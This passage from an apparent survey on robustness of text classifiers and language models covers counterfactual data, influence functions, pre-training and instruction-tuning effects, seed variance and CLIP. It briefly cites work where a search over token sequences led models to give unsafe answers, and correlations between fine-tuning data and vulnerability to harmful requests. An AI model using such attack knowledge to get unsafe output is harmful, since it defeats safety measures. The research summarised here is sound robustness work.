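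The edits can also introduce new shortcuts. Contradiction was already the most common label for SNLI examples with a negation in the second sentence, and counterfactual editing made it more common. On test examples where a negation did not signal a contradiction, training on the edited data gave 49.6% accuracy, compared with 57.5% for ordinary data. On MNLI, which contains different kinds of text, training on edited SNLI data made almost no difference to BERT's accuracy (60.2% compared with 59.7%) and lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

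*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that counterfactual examples gave no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data, and sometimes led to lower accuracy on deliberately difficult examples. Results for sentiment are more favourable. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to write freer counterfactual film reviews, which gave better accuracy than human-edited reviews when used for training, in most tests on other kinds of text.

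Most of this evidence concerns accuracy on unfamiliar texts. None of these three studies of counterfactual data ran an attack such as TextFooler, so their results show what classifiers learn from edited examples but not how well those classifiers withstand attacks.

### Tracing an error back to training texts

Zheng and colleagues' score describes how a model treats a training text, so it only indirectly measures what that text contributes to errors on other texts. Influence functions estimate that contribution directly. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* popularised them for neural networks in 2017, and Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) applied them to text classifiers in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*. They found the method particularly useful for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from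 another, where highlighting important words often explains little.

The influence of a training example z on a test example z_test is

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The formula estimates how the loss on z_test would change if z had slightly more weight in training. Suppose a model has one parameter, the two gradients are 2 and 3, and H is 4. The influence is −2 × 3/4 = −1.5, so giving z more weight would lower the loss on z_test. If z is one of 1,000 training examples, removing it would raise that loss by about 1.5/1,000 = 0.0015.

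*Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (Cohen et al., 2019) used influence functions to study adversarial images. For an ordinary image, the training examples that most supported the prediction were usually the image's nearest neighbours in the network's internal layers. For adversarial images, this match was much weaker, and a detector based on the difference worked against six attacks on three datasets. Researchers have since adapted the detector to text. The mismatch suggests that an adversarial input resembles one set of training examples while its prediction depends on another, but it does not show that removing either set would prevent the error.

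The estimates are also less reliable for large networks. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, notes that they take a lot of computation and can be numerically unstable, because training pushes the gradients towards zero. The theory behind the formula suits convex losses, and BERT's loss may be far from convex. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the approximation can fail when retraining would change the parameters a lot, and that influence functions do not certify robustness.

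A direct check would be to remove the training texts that most support an adversarial error, fine-tune the model again and see whether the error disappears. One retraining would not be enough, because Si and colleagues found that about three-quarters of BERT's adversarial errors on IMDB disappeared when only the seed changed. The comparison would need many runs with and without those texts, and a new attack on each model.

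## Which training data matters in pre-trained models

Experiments on single training texts change only the fine-tuning set, which is the last and usually the smallest body of text that a classifier learns from. A current chat model learns from several bodies of text in turn. Pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token, produces a "base model". Instruction tuning then trains it on instructions paired with suitable answers. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Anyone who has the parameters can then fine-tune the model again for a narrower task.

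Let θ₀ be the random starting parameters, and let each A be a training procedure that takes a set of parameters and a dataset. The final parameters are then

θ = A_task(A_pref(A_inst(A_pre(θ₀, D_pre), D_inst), D_pref), D_task)

A BERT classifier goes through only A_pre and A_task. In R(f, D, D*), D is D_task, the only one of these datasets that Dang and colleagues varied in their 13-feature study. The earlier datasets influence f itself, so a comparison of two pre-trained models is often partly a comparison of their pre-training corpora.

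### Learning from rare counterexamples

Pre-trained classifiers cope better than others with misleading patterns in their fine-tuning data. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) investigated why in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. In MNLI, for example, a classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another. The second sentence usually does follow when it reuses the words of the first, so a classifier can score well by checking for shared words.

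The HANS test set exposes this shortcut. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" contains every word of "The manager saw the tourists" but does not imply it. PAWS does the same for the paraphrase task QQP, with pairs of questions that contain the same words in a different order but have different meanings.

| Model | Pre-training text | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
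| BERT base, not pre-trained | none | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

On HANS, where random guessing scores about 50%, accuracy rose with both model size and the amount of pre-training text. RoBERTa's developers also changed the tokeniser and the training procedure, so the extra text may not account for all of its advantage over BERT. On PAWS, pre-training made little difference.

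Tu and colleagues found that pre-trained models need rare counterexamples in the MNLI training data to overcome the word-overlap shortcut, and that pre-training alone is not enough. In 727 of MNLI's 393,000 training pairs, the second sentence reuses only words from the first but does not follow from it. To test whether such cases matter, the researchers ranked all the pairs labeled "does not follow" by word overlap and removed increasing numbers from the top. Accuracy on HANS dropped sharply. When the removals reached 6.4% (apparently of the whole training set, or about 25,000 pairs), most of the pre-trained models were close to guessing. Removing the same number of random pairs did no harm.

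The fine-tuning set therefore contained the evidence against the shortcut, and pre-training enabled the model to learn from so few examples. Without pre-training, BERT learned nothing useful about HANS from the same 727 pairs. It also seems to matter which sentence types the counterexamples cover. About 85% of the 727 pairs belong to one of the three sentence types in HANS, and BERT base scored 75.8% on that type but only 59.1% and 52.7% on the other two.

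QQP contains 247 counterexamples of the PAWS kind, but these are harder to learn from than HANS examples. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on HANS, accuracy soon reached 100%. With the same number of PAWS examples (11,990), the models had difficulty reaching 90%. PAWS sentences have a more complex structure and average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS.

Training BERT on QQP together with several related datasets raised its accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. Most of this gain also depended on the counterexamples in QQP. Removing 228 of them lowered accuracy to 38.2%, while removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%.

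The length of training matters too. BERT's accuracy on MNLI stopped improving after about three epochs, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth, because the loss on the counterexamples falls more slowly. An engineer who stops training when MNLI accuracy levels off would miss this improvement.

These results suggest a risk in making BERT robust by discarding hard texts, as in the experiments that trained it on the most robust half of the data. Counterexamples are slow to learn, so a filter that keeps low-loss texts would probably remove many of them. The resulting classifier might resist TextFooler better but rely more on word overlap. Neither line of work tested this. HANS and PAWS are fixed test sets, so they measure reliance on a known shortcut rather than resistance to a search like TextFooler's.

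### Faulty sentences in pre-training

Real pre-training corpora are so large and varied that the effect of any one component is hard to isolate. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing a language. Its strings consist of the symbols 1, 2 and 3, and a seven-level grammar determines which strings are valid. For example, the higher-level symbol 11 can turn into 8 8, and each 8 can turn into 3 1 1 or 1 2, so 11 can produce 3 1 1 1 2. Typical strings are a few hundred symbols long.

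Small GPT-2 models were pre-trained on strings from this language, then given the first 50 symbols of new strings to complete. Each of these symbols had a 15% chance of being replaced by a random one. A completion counted as correct only if it formed a valid string with the original opening, so the model had to infer that opening from the corrupted one.

| Errors in the pre-training strings | Accuracy after a corrupted opening |
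|---|---|
| None | about 30% |
| 15% of symbols replaced at random | about 79% |
| 10% of the symbols one level up replaced at random | about 82% |
| 5% of the symbols one level up replaced by a fixed rule | about 60% |

The results were similar whether all of the pre-training strings or only 10% of them came from the faulty process. Unlike the errors in the test, an error one level up changes a whole group of symbols. Training on random errors of this kind still helped about as much as training on single-symbol errors, while errors that followed a fixed rule helped less. The models therefore seem to have learned something more general than how to undo one kind of mistake.

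This is unusually direct evidence for a data-centric explanation, because the network, the tokens and the loss were the same in every case. However, the benefit appeared only when the model generated text at a low temperature, which makes it favour the most probable next symbol. At a temperature of 1, models trained on faulty strings always continued a corrupted opening with more errors, though they mostly continued a correct one correctly. Allen-Zhu and Li call this a "mode switch". The data taught the model to produce both correct and faulty text, and the temperature, which is not part of the training data, determined whether the model corrected errors or made more of them.

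The experiment used random errors, so it provides no evidence about resistance to an attacker who searches for the worst ones. The researchers also ran each setting only once. Typos and grammatical mistakes are already common in natural corpora, and the results suggest that developers who clean their pre-training data too thoroughly could make their models less robust, but an artificial grammar cannot show how large this effect would be.

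### Instruction tuning and unusual tokens

Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that a model might need instruction tuning to stay in its correct mode at higher temperatures. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, found a related effect in real language models.

A subword tokeniser always splits a text into the same tokens, but its vocabulary usually allows other splits. The word "cat", for instance, could be one token or the two tokens "c" and "at". The researchers gave models such unusual token sequences directly. Because every letter stays the same, nobody can dispute that the meaning does too, as they can in almost every test that uses synonyms.

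Three instruction-tuned models were tested on 20 benchmarks, with the text split either at random or into single characters. The table shows how much of its normal score each model kept on average.

| Model | Random tokens | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

None of the models was trained on text cut up in this way. On some tasks, an unusual sequence even helped. Grouping the digits of large numbers from the right instead of from the left raised Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting them from 36.5% to 70.2%.

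Base models did far worse than tuned ones. With single characters as input, the base versions of Llama and OLMo wrote text in which at most 32% of the words were common English words. One answer began "I aam glade tio hear". Most of the improvement came with instruction tuning, before preference tuning started. This is some evidence that preference data contributes less than instruction data to this kind of robustness, but it covers only one preference-tuning method, DPO.

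To find out which part of instruction tuning was responsible, Zheng, Liu and colleagues trained a base Llama model with 1 billion parameters on instructions and answers, then repeated the training with one change at a time:

- Instruction tuning normally computes the loss only on the answer. Computing it on the instruction as well, as pre-training would, left the model robust.
- Replacing the special chat format with the plain labels "Question" and "Answer" also left it robust.
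- Removing all markers between instruction and answer destroyed the effect. The share of correctly spelled words fell from 79% to 7%.
- Keeping the chat format but filling both parts with pieces of a single answer gave only 18%.

The model therefore needed training texts with the request and reply in separate turns, divided by a marker. Two further tests suggest why. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B correctly repeated a word given in unusual tokens 90.8% of the time, almost as often as the instruction-tuned version (92.0%). But when shown a misspelled word and a correctly spelled word in unusual tokens, and asked which was misspelled, both versions answered at roughly chance level. Both seem to understand the word but to treat it as misspelled. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it produces more misspellings, whereas an instruction-tuned model has learned to answer in fluent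 prose however the request is written.

The tokeniser and architecture were the same before and after instruction tuning, so neither can fully explain why one version fails and the other does not. The finding does not clearly support a data-centric explanation either, because the same answers had opposite effects depending on how they were arranged. It also concerns the quality of generated text. A base model that generates nonsense might still classify the same input correctly, since it recognises the words.

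Random token sequences are also a milder test than deliberately chosen ones. Zheng, Liu and colleagues cite work by Geh and colleagues in which a search over token sequences led models to give unsafe answers.

### Typos and synonyms in large models

A model that handles unusual tokens may not handle real typos. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that instruction tuning raised models' scores but did not seem to make them more robust to typos, especially when typos were frequent. This is compatible with the result on unusual tokens, because a typo replaces or removes letters and so destroys information that an unusual token sequence preserves. The studies also measured different things, and a model can reply fluently to a misspelled question but still get the answer wrong.

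Swapped synonyms also remain a problem. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to rewrite whole test questions with synonyms and reports statistically significant effects on the scores of recent models, including GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b. The rewrites were not chosen to fool a particular model, so a targeted attack could have a larger effect.

In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a language model graded students' answers before and after automatic changes to the text. Typos and simulated scanning errors lowered its accuracy, and synonym swaps harmed its reliability most, while paraphrases had almost no effect or a slightly positive one. The synonym result is hard to interpret because, in some of the study's examples, the model marked an answer wrong after a swap had changed its meaning or broken its grammar, which may have been the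 right decision. As with TextFooler, some of the apparent fragility may come from the perturbations.

### Larger models and robustness

Larger models usually lose less performance to typos. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, a 10% typo rate reduced the performance of small Gemma models by 9.9% and that of large ones by 3.7%. The OLMo family showed a similar trend, but typos lowered every model's performance. Size helped less in the tokeniser experiment by Altıntaş and colleagues.

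Results are less consistent for attacks that search for a weakness. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested Pythia and Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, mostly on classification tasks, with an attack that used the model's gradients to guide its search. Larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. The attack succeeded more often when it used more computing power, against both ordinary and adversarially trained models.

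Size made a clearer difference after adversarial training. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to improve, although they used more computing power, and their defences often carried over better to a new type of attack. In the HANS result, larger pre-trained models also made better use of rare counterexamples. A model's size therefore seems to affect how much it gains from relevant training data.

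Comparisons within a model family do not always isolate the effect of size, because developers often train the larger models on more text. Pythia's developers used the same corpus for every size, so its irregular results are good evidence that extra parameters alone do not reliably protect a classifier against a search for adversarial inputs.

### Fine-tuning a model that others have already trained

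Many developers start from a classifier that someone else has fine-tuned. In *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 45,688 text classifiers from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. They identified which model, if any, each classifier was built from, using ChatGPT to read the descriptions where necessary. About 65% were built from another model. Many of these came from the same few popular models, whose weaknesses could spread widely if new models inherit them.

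The researchers selected ten pairs, each consisting of an original model and its fine-tuned successor, and tested them with six attacks on texts from four English sentiment datasets. They then subtracted the original model's attack success rate (ASR) from the successor's:

δ = ASR(successor) − ASR(original)

The result is a difference in percentage points, although it is reported in the study as a per cent increase. The average rise is 12.60 in the abstract, which the introduction attributes to models with the BERT architecture, but the detailed results give 16.84 for the eight BERT pairs. The 12.60 figure is probably the average for all ten pairs, which would mean that the ASR of the two ELECTRA pairs fell by about 4 points on average.

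The increase for BERT may not be due to a loss of robustness. Qin and colleagues define ASR as the share of all adversarial texts that a model gets wrong, so errors it would have made without an attack can count as successful attacks. Several successors also perform a different task from the original. The largest increase, more than 35 points, came when a financial sentiment classifier became a classifier of environmental, social and governance topics. Another, of more than 30 points, came when an English hate speech detector became a Spanish harassment detector. There is little reason to expect such models to label English film reviews correctly, and it is unclear what would count as a correct answer. Three of the eight pairs also start from the same model, so they are not independent.

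One proposed explanation for the ELECTRA result is the model's pre-training. One network replaces some words in a text, and ELECTRA learns to detect which words are replacements. This is close to what a defence against word swaps needs, and faulty strings were also helpful in the artificial language. But ELECTRA had this training before either model in a pair was fine-tuned, so it doesn't directly explain why the successors were more robust than the originals. With only two pairs, the difference could also be due to chance or to the particular tasks.

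Successors tended to share weaknesses with the original models. Of the samples that defeated an original model, 78.57% also defeated its successor, compared with 58.24% of samples in general. The study's introduction gives the first figure as 71.3%. It is also unclear whether the researchers reused the altered texts or attacked the unaltered versions again. If they attacked the unaltered versions again, the result would show that some texts are easier to attack, but not necessarily that successors inherit weaknesses.

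Properties of the later fine-tuning set might help to predict such changes. For a chat model, Pandey and colleagues computed rank correlations between 13 properties of six fine-tuning sets and the model's later vulnerability to harmful requests. Ten of these properties describe prompts and answers separately:

| Property | Correlation, prompts | Correlation, answers |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.71 | 0.70 |
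| Length in tokens | −0.25 | 0.71 |
| Variety of words (type-token ratio) | 0.61 | −0.71 |
| Positive sentiment | −0.66 | −0.04 |
| Readability score | −0.30 | −0.40 |

The other three properties measure how similar the prompts are to the answers, and their correlations ranged from −0.41 to 0.04. Only toxicity had a strong correlation of the same sign for both prompts and answers. More varied wording in the prompts was correlated with greater vulnerability, but more varied wording in the answers was correlated with less, so varied data does not always make a model safer. With only six datasets, none of the 13 correlations is statistically significant at the 5% level.

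### Undisclosed training data

Poor documentation already limits research on fine-tuning sets. Qin and colleagues found about 29,000 chains of models, but only ten remained after they excluded those with an undeclared dataset or a model with fewer than 30 downloads a month.

The problem is greater for pre-training because developers of leading models rarely disclose their corpora, and many who release a model's parameters keep the data private. Outside researchers then cannot measure the corpus's properties, such as how many misspellings it contains, check whether it includes the test texts, or retrain the model without part of it. When two such models differ in robustness, a difference in data may be the cause, but a model-centric study would count its effect as an effect of architecture.

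Researchers can still intervene in the later stages of training, as in the instruction-tuning experiments, which started from a base model. They can also use open models such as OLMo 2, whose developers publish the training data and the model from each training stage. These models are smaller than the leading commercial ones, and OLMo 2 was the least robust of the three models tested with unusual tokens, so findings about its training data may not apply to stronger systems.

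## Measuring the joint effect of model and data

A study that varies only the model or only the data can give misleading results, even with full access to the training data, because the effect of each on robustness can depend on the other.

### Two models and two corpora

Suppose researchers fine-tune models A and B on each of two corpora and run the same attack on all four classifiers. The table shows invented attack success rates (ASR), where lower means more robust.

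| | Corpus 1 | Corpus 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Model B | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Average | 85% | 65% | 75% |

The two models have the same average ASR, so the average effect of the model is zero. Yet B is 10 points more robust on corpus 1, and A is 10 points more robust on corpus 2. Moving from corpus 1 to corpus 2 lowers the ASR by 30 points for A but only 10 for B.

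B would look like the better design in a model-centric study that used only corpus 1, and A would look better in one that used only corpus 2. In a data-centric study of A, changing the corpus would change the ASR by 30 points, three times as much as for B. Researchers who averaged over both corpora would conclude that the model does not matter, although picking the right model for each corpus lowers the ASR by 10 points. All of these measurements would be correct, but it would be a mistake to generalise from them.

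Statisticians call this kind of dependence an interaction. Each cell of the table is a sum of four parts:

ASR = overall mean + model effect + data effect + interaction

For model A on corpus 1, the sum of the overall mean, model effect, data effect and interaction is 75 + 0 + 10 + 5 = 90. For model B on corpus 1, it is 75 + 0 + 10 − 5 = 80. Estimating the interaction requires all four cells because it depends on how much the data effect differs between the models, which here is (90 − 60) − (80 − 70) = 20 points. A study that covers only one row or column of the table cannot detect the interaction.

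Similar reversals occur in real comparisons. Neerudu and colleagues found that GPT-2 was much more robust than BERT to character changes when recognising paraphrases, but slightly less robust on STS-B. Interactions may be smaller among closely related models. In the 13-feature study, results from three classifiers predicted the ASR of a fourth with an average error of 4.5 to 7.5 points.

A two-by-two experiment estimates the interaction from four measurements, so the estimate combines their sampling errors. With 100 correctly classified test texts per cell, the standard error in the invented example would be about 8 points, and even a 20-point interaction would be only moderately certain. Each corpus also normally supplies its own test texts, so researchers would have to attack every classifier on both sets, which works only if the two corpora use the same labels.

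### How readily a model detects a perturbation

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, asked why a model copes with some perturbations and not with others. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who designed the bottleneck layer.) Their hypothesis is that a perturbation harms a model more if the model can easily learn to detect it. They call this property learnability, and measure it for each combination of model, perturbation and dataset in four steps:

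1. Give every text a random label, 0 or 1, regardless of its real label. Nothing in the texts now predicts the label.
2. Perturb each training text labelled 1 with probability p, and leave the texts labelled 0 unchanged. The perturbation is now the only clue.
3. Train the model on these texts.
4. Take the test texts labelled 1 and measure the model's accuracy on them twice, once with all of them perturbed and once with none of them perturbed.

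Learnability is the difference between the two accuracies:

learnability = accuracy on perturbed texts − accuracy on the same texts unperturbed

With 20,000 training texts and p = 0.01, about 10,000 texts have the label 1, and about 100 of those contain the perturbation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trained model gives the label 1 to 85% of the perturbed test texts and to 50% of the same texts without the perturbation. The learnability is then 0.85 − 0.50 = 0.35. At p = 1, the perturbation separates the two labels perfectly. All the models learned to use it, and learnability reached its maximum of 1.

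The random labels are essential. If the researchers had perturbed only the positive film reviews, a model could have separated the groups by words such as "charming", and the researchers would have learned little about the perturbation from its accuracy. Random assignment serves the same purpose in a medical trial, where it keeps the treated and untreated patients from differing systematically in other ways.

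Zhang and colleagues repeated the procedure for eight values of p between 0.001 and 1, with three random seeds for each value. They summarised the results as the area under the curve of learnability against p, with p on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to small values of p, where the perturbations differed most. If the logarithm is to base 10, the highest possible area is 3.

They tested BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and TextRNN, a recurrent network. The eight perturbations included keyboard typos, shuffled words, doubled punctuation marks and "leet" spelling, in which digits replace letters, as in "qui3t". In a separate experiment, they trained the same models on clean texts with the real labels and measured robustness as accuracy on perturbed texts minus accuracy on clean ones. This difference is usually negative, and a value closer to zero means a more robust model. They also measured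 how much accuracy on perturbed texts rose after data augmentation, which here means adding perturbed copies to the training set.

| Dataset | Rank correlation of learnability with robustness | Rank correlation of learnability with the gain from augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | −0.643 | 0.756 |
| Yelp | −0.821 | 0.846 |
| QQP | −0.695 | 0.750 |

Perturbations that a model could easily learn to detect thus tended to reduce its accuracy more, although it had seen none of them during its ordinary training. Augmentation also helped most against these perturbations. A larger loss of accuracy leaves more to regain, but Zhang and colleagues argue that this only partly explains the result and that learnability influences both the loss and the gain.

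Learnability depends on the pairing of model and perturbation, as a comparison of two models on IMDB shows:

| Perturbation | XLNet | TextRNN |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled words | 1.740 | 0.594 |
| Keyboard typos | 1.590 | 1.563 |
| Doubled punctuation | 1.086 | 2.050 |
| Leet spelling | 1.816 | 2.463 |
| Average of all eight | 1.63 | 1.74 |

The averages are close, but XLNet detected shuffled words far more readily than TextRNN did, and doubled punctuation far less readily. One plausible reason is that XLNet learned normal word order in pre-training, so shuffled sentences differ sharply from the text it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pre-training corpora may already have contained noise such as doubled punctuation, in which case it would stand out less.

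How learnable a perturbation is also depends on the dataset, so a ranking of perturbations from one dataset may not hold for another. Averaged over the four models, shuffling was the least learnable perturbation on Yelp but the third most learnable on QQP, which consists of pairs of questions.

The correlations are weaker evidence than their p-values (below 0.001) suggest. On IMDB, they rest on 32 points, but each point pairs one of only four models with one of eight perturbations, so the points are not independent. With eight independent cases, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. The result also depends on how the researchers summarise learnability. On IMDB, its correlation with robustness was −0.636 when they measured it only at p = 0.02, but −0.158 at p = 0.05. A weak correlation is unsurprising at p = 1, where nearly every pair was at the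 maximum, but that does not explain the weak correlation at p = 0.05, where the pairs still differed widely.

Zhang and colleagues applied the same kinds of perturbation to every text without searching for the most harmful version, so the correlations may not extend to adversarial attacks such as TextFooler. The method also requires a perturbation that leaves a recognisable trace. They excluded swaps of gendered words, for example, because the resulting text looks like any other text, and a good synonym swap might also leave no trace.

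Zhang and colleagues also state that they have not shown learnability to be a cause of poor robustness. The random labels isolate the effect of the perturbation on a model trained to detect it, but the link between that effect and robustness is only a correlation. One way to test the link would be to make a perturbation harder to detect and see whether robustness improves. They suggest contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of clean and perturbed texts together. Tao and colleagues did something similar when they gave BERT misspelled copies of sentences. BERT became more robust to misspellings, but they did not measure learnability.

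### Easy features and contrary evidence

A model can also fail because it relies on a misleading feature of the training data. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested whether two quantities predict when this happens: how easily the model can extract the misleading feature compared with the correct one, and how much of the training data contradicts the misleading feature.

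In one example task, a model must decide whether a sentence is grammatical. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical because "no" is in a position that permits "ever". "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is ungrammatical because "not" is inside a clause about the student, where it does not permit the "ever" that follows the clause. If nearly all the grammatical training sentences contain a negation and nearly all the ungrammatical ones do not, a model can score well by looking for words such as "no" and "not". The position of the negation is the target feature t, which always predicts the label, and the presence of a negation anywhere in the sentence is the spurious feature s.

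To measure how easily a model extracts a feature, the researchers used minimum description length (MDL). They trained a classifier to detect the feature on a first block of examples, used it to predict the labels of the next block, then retrained it on everything so far and repeated the process. Each label costs −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct answer. A prediction with q = 0.99 costs about 0.01 bits, while a guess with q = 0.5 costs 1 bit. A feature that the classifier learns from few examples therefore has a low total. The relative extractability of the target feature is

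MDL(s) / MDL(t)

A value above 1 means that the model extracts the target feature more easily than the spurious one.

Lovering and colleagues measured contrary evidence as the share of training examples that, like the sentence about the student who was not wrong, contain the spurious feature without the target feature. They varied this share from 0% to 50%.

The first experiments used a small recurrent network and invented sequences of ten numbers, where the spurious feature was whether the sequence contained a 2. When the target feature was whether it contained a 1, relative extractability was about 1.3, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the spurious feature. When the target feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, relative extractability was only 0.001, and the network kept relying on the number 2 even when a large share of the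 examples contradicted it.

To test pre-trained models, the researchers generated 20 sets of English sentences from templates, each with a different pair of features. For each set, they recorded the lowest share of contrary examples at which the fine-tuned model achieved an F-score above 0.99 on the test sentences. The easier the target feature was to extract relative to the spurious one, the fewer contrary examples the model needed. The rank correlation between this relative ease and the share needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. In some cases the target was the easier feature, and the model relied on it even when no training example contradicted the spurious one.

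Model and data interact. The same number of counterexamples to a shortcut can be enough for one model and useless for another, and a shortcut in the training data does no harm if the model extracts the correct feature more easily than the shortcut. This interaction fits Tu and colleagues' finding that BERT needed pre-training to learn from the rare counterexamples in MNLI.

Easy extraction helps robustness when the pattern determines the correct label and harms it when the pattern is noise or a shortcut. This difference explains why the finding only seems to contradict the work on learnability, where patterns that a model detects easily make it less robust.

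Extractability depends on pre-training data as well as architecture. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) pre-trained RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and found that with enough data, the model came to prefer linguistic features to superficial ones. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) tested the same two factors in models that learn from rewards instead of labelled answers, and found that they also prefer easily extracted features.

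Lovering and colleagues do not claim that extractability causes a model to use a feature. They propose testing this by training a model on an intermediate task that makes the target feature easier to extract, then checking whether it needs fewer contrary examples. Their test sentences, like those in HANS, target a known shortcut. An attack such as TextFooler may instead exploit thousands of weak cues at once, which nobody can fully list in advance.

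### One hundred BERTs from the same data

Extractability and contrary evidence leave a good deal of variation unexplained. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, starting each run from the same pre-trained parameters and using the same training texts. The runs differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights of the small output layer and the order of the texts.

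On ordinary MNLI test examples, all 100 classifiers scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS, which tests for the word-overlap shortcut, some results were very different. The table covers four kinds of sentence pair in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it.

| First sentence → second sentence | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
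| The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists → The presidents saw the tourists | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 points |
| The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |

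Chance affected how well the classifiers handled subject-object swaps. Some got most of them right and others got none right, although they had the same architecture, pre-training, loss and training texts. But every classifier failed on passive sentences, so the model and data together determined the outcome for those.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT's training loss has many equally good minima, and that small random differences decide which one a run reaches. Later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues examined the same 100 classifiers and found that those that had learned some syntax lay in a separate basin of the loss from those that relied on word overlap. McCoy and colleagues propose one model-centric remedy and one data-centric remedy. Stronger built-in preferences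 might steer a model towards the better solutions, and training data that covers more kinds of sentence might remove the worse ones.

Variation of this size can easily produce a false difference between two architectures or two datasets. For subject-object swaps, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 24 points (17 × √2). Establishing a true difference of 10 points between two models would take roughly 23 runs of each, enough to reduce the standard error of the difference to 5 points. In the two-by-two example, a single run per cell could suggest an interaction where none exists.

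The amount of variation also depends on the model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned BERT base and BERT large 1,000 times each on MRPC, the paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the test error rate was 0.80 points for BERT base and 2.24 for BERT large. Part of this variation arises because a finite test set happens to suit some runs better than others. The estimated standard deviation on an unlimited supply of test texts was only 0.21 points for BERT base, but 2.08 for BERT large. Repeated runs therefore matter far more for some models than for others.

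These two studies measured accuracy without an attack. Nearly every TextFooler attack succeeded against each of Si and colleagues' retrained BERT classifiers, so the classifiers differed mainly in which altered texts fooled them.

### Eliminating possible causes of CLIP's robustness

A new model that is more robust than its predecessors usually differs from them in several ways. Researchers can change one difference at a time and see whether the advantage disappears. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, did this for CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images.

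CLIP was unusually robust to natural changes in the test images. Most models trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of its test set. CLIP loses about 6. More accurate models also tend to be more accurate on new test sets, so the researchers compared each model with ordinary models of the same accuracy:

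effective robustness = accuracy on the new test set − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

The function β gives the accuracy expected of an ImageNet-trained model on the new test set. If such models score 63% on the new set when they score 75% on ImageNet, a model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on the new set has an effective robustness of 6 points.

Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes:

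| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training images | Earlier studies trained models on random subsets | Accuracy changed, effective robustness did not |
| Captions during training | Train on the same ImageNet photographs with captions or with class labels | Both followed the same trend |
| Text prompts at test time | More than 100 experiments with different prompts | Any gain came with a matching loss of accuracy |
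| Contrastive loss | Train on ImageNet with several contrastive methods | Little or no effective robustness |
| Choice of training images | Train on photographs from YFCC, a varied collection from Flickr | Effective robustness rose |

To test the effect of captions, the researchers built a new dataset by recovering the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They then trained one model on the captions and another on class labels, using exactly the same images. Neither model came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

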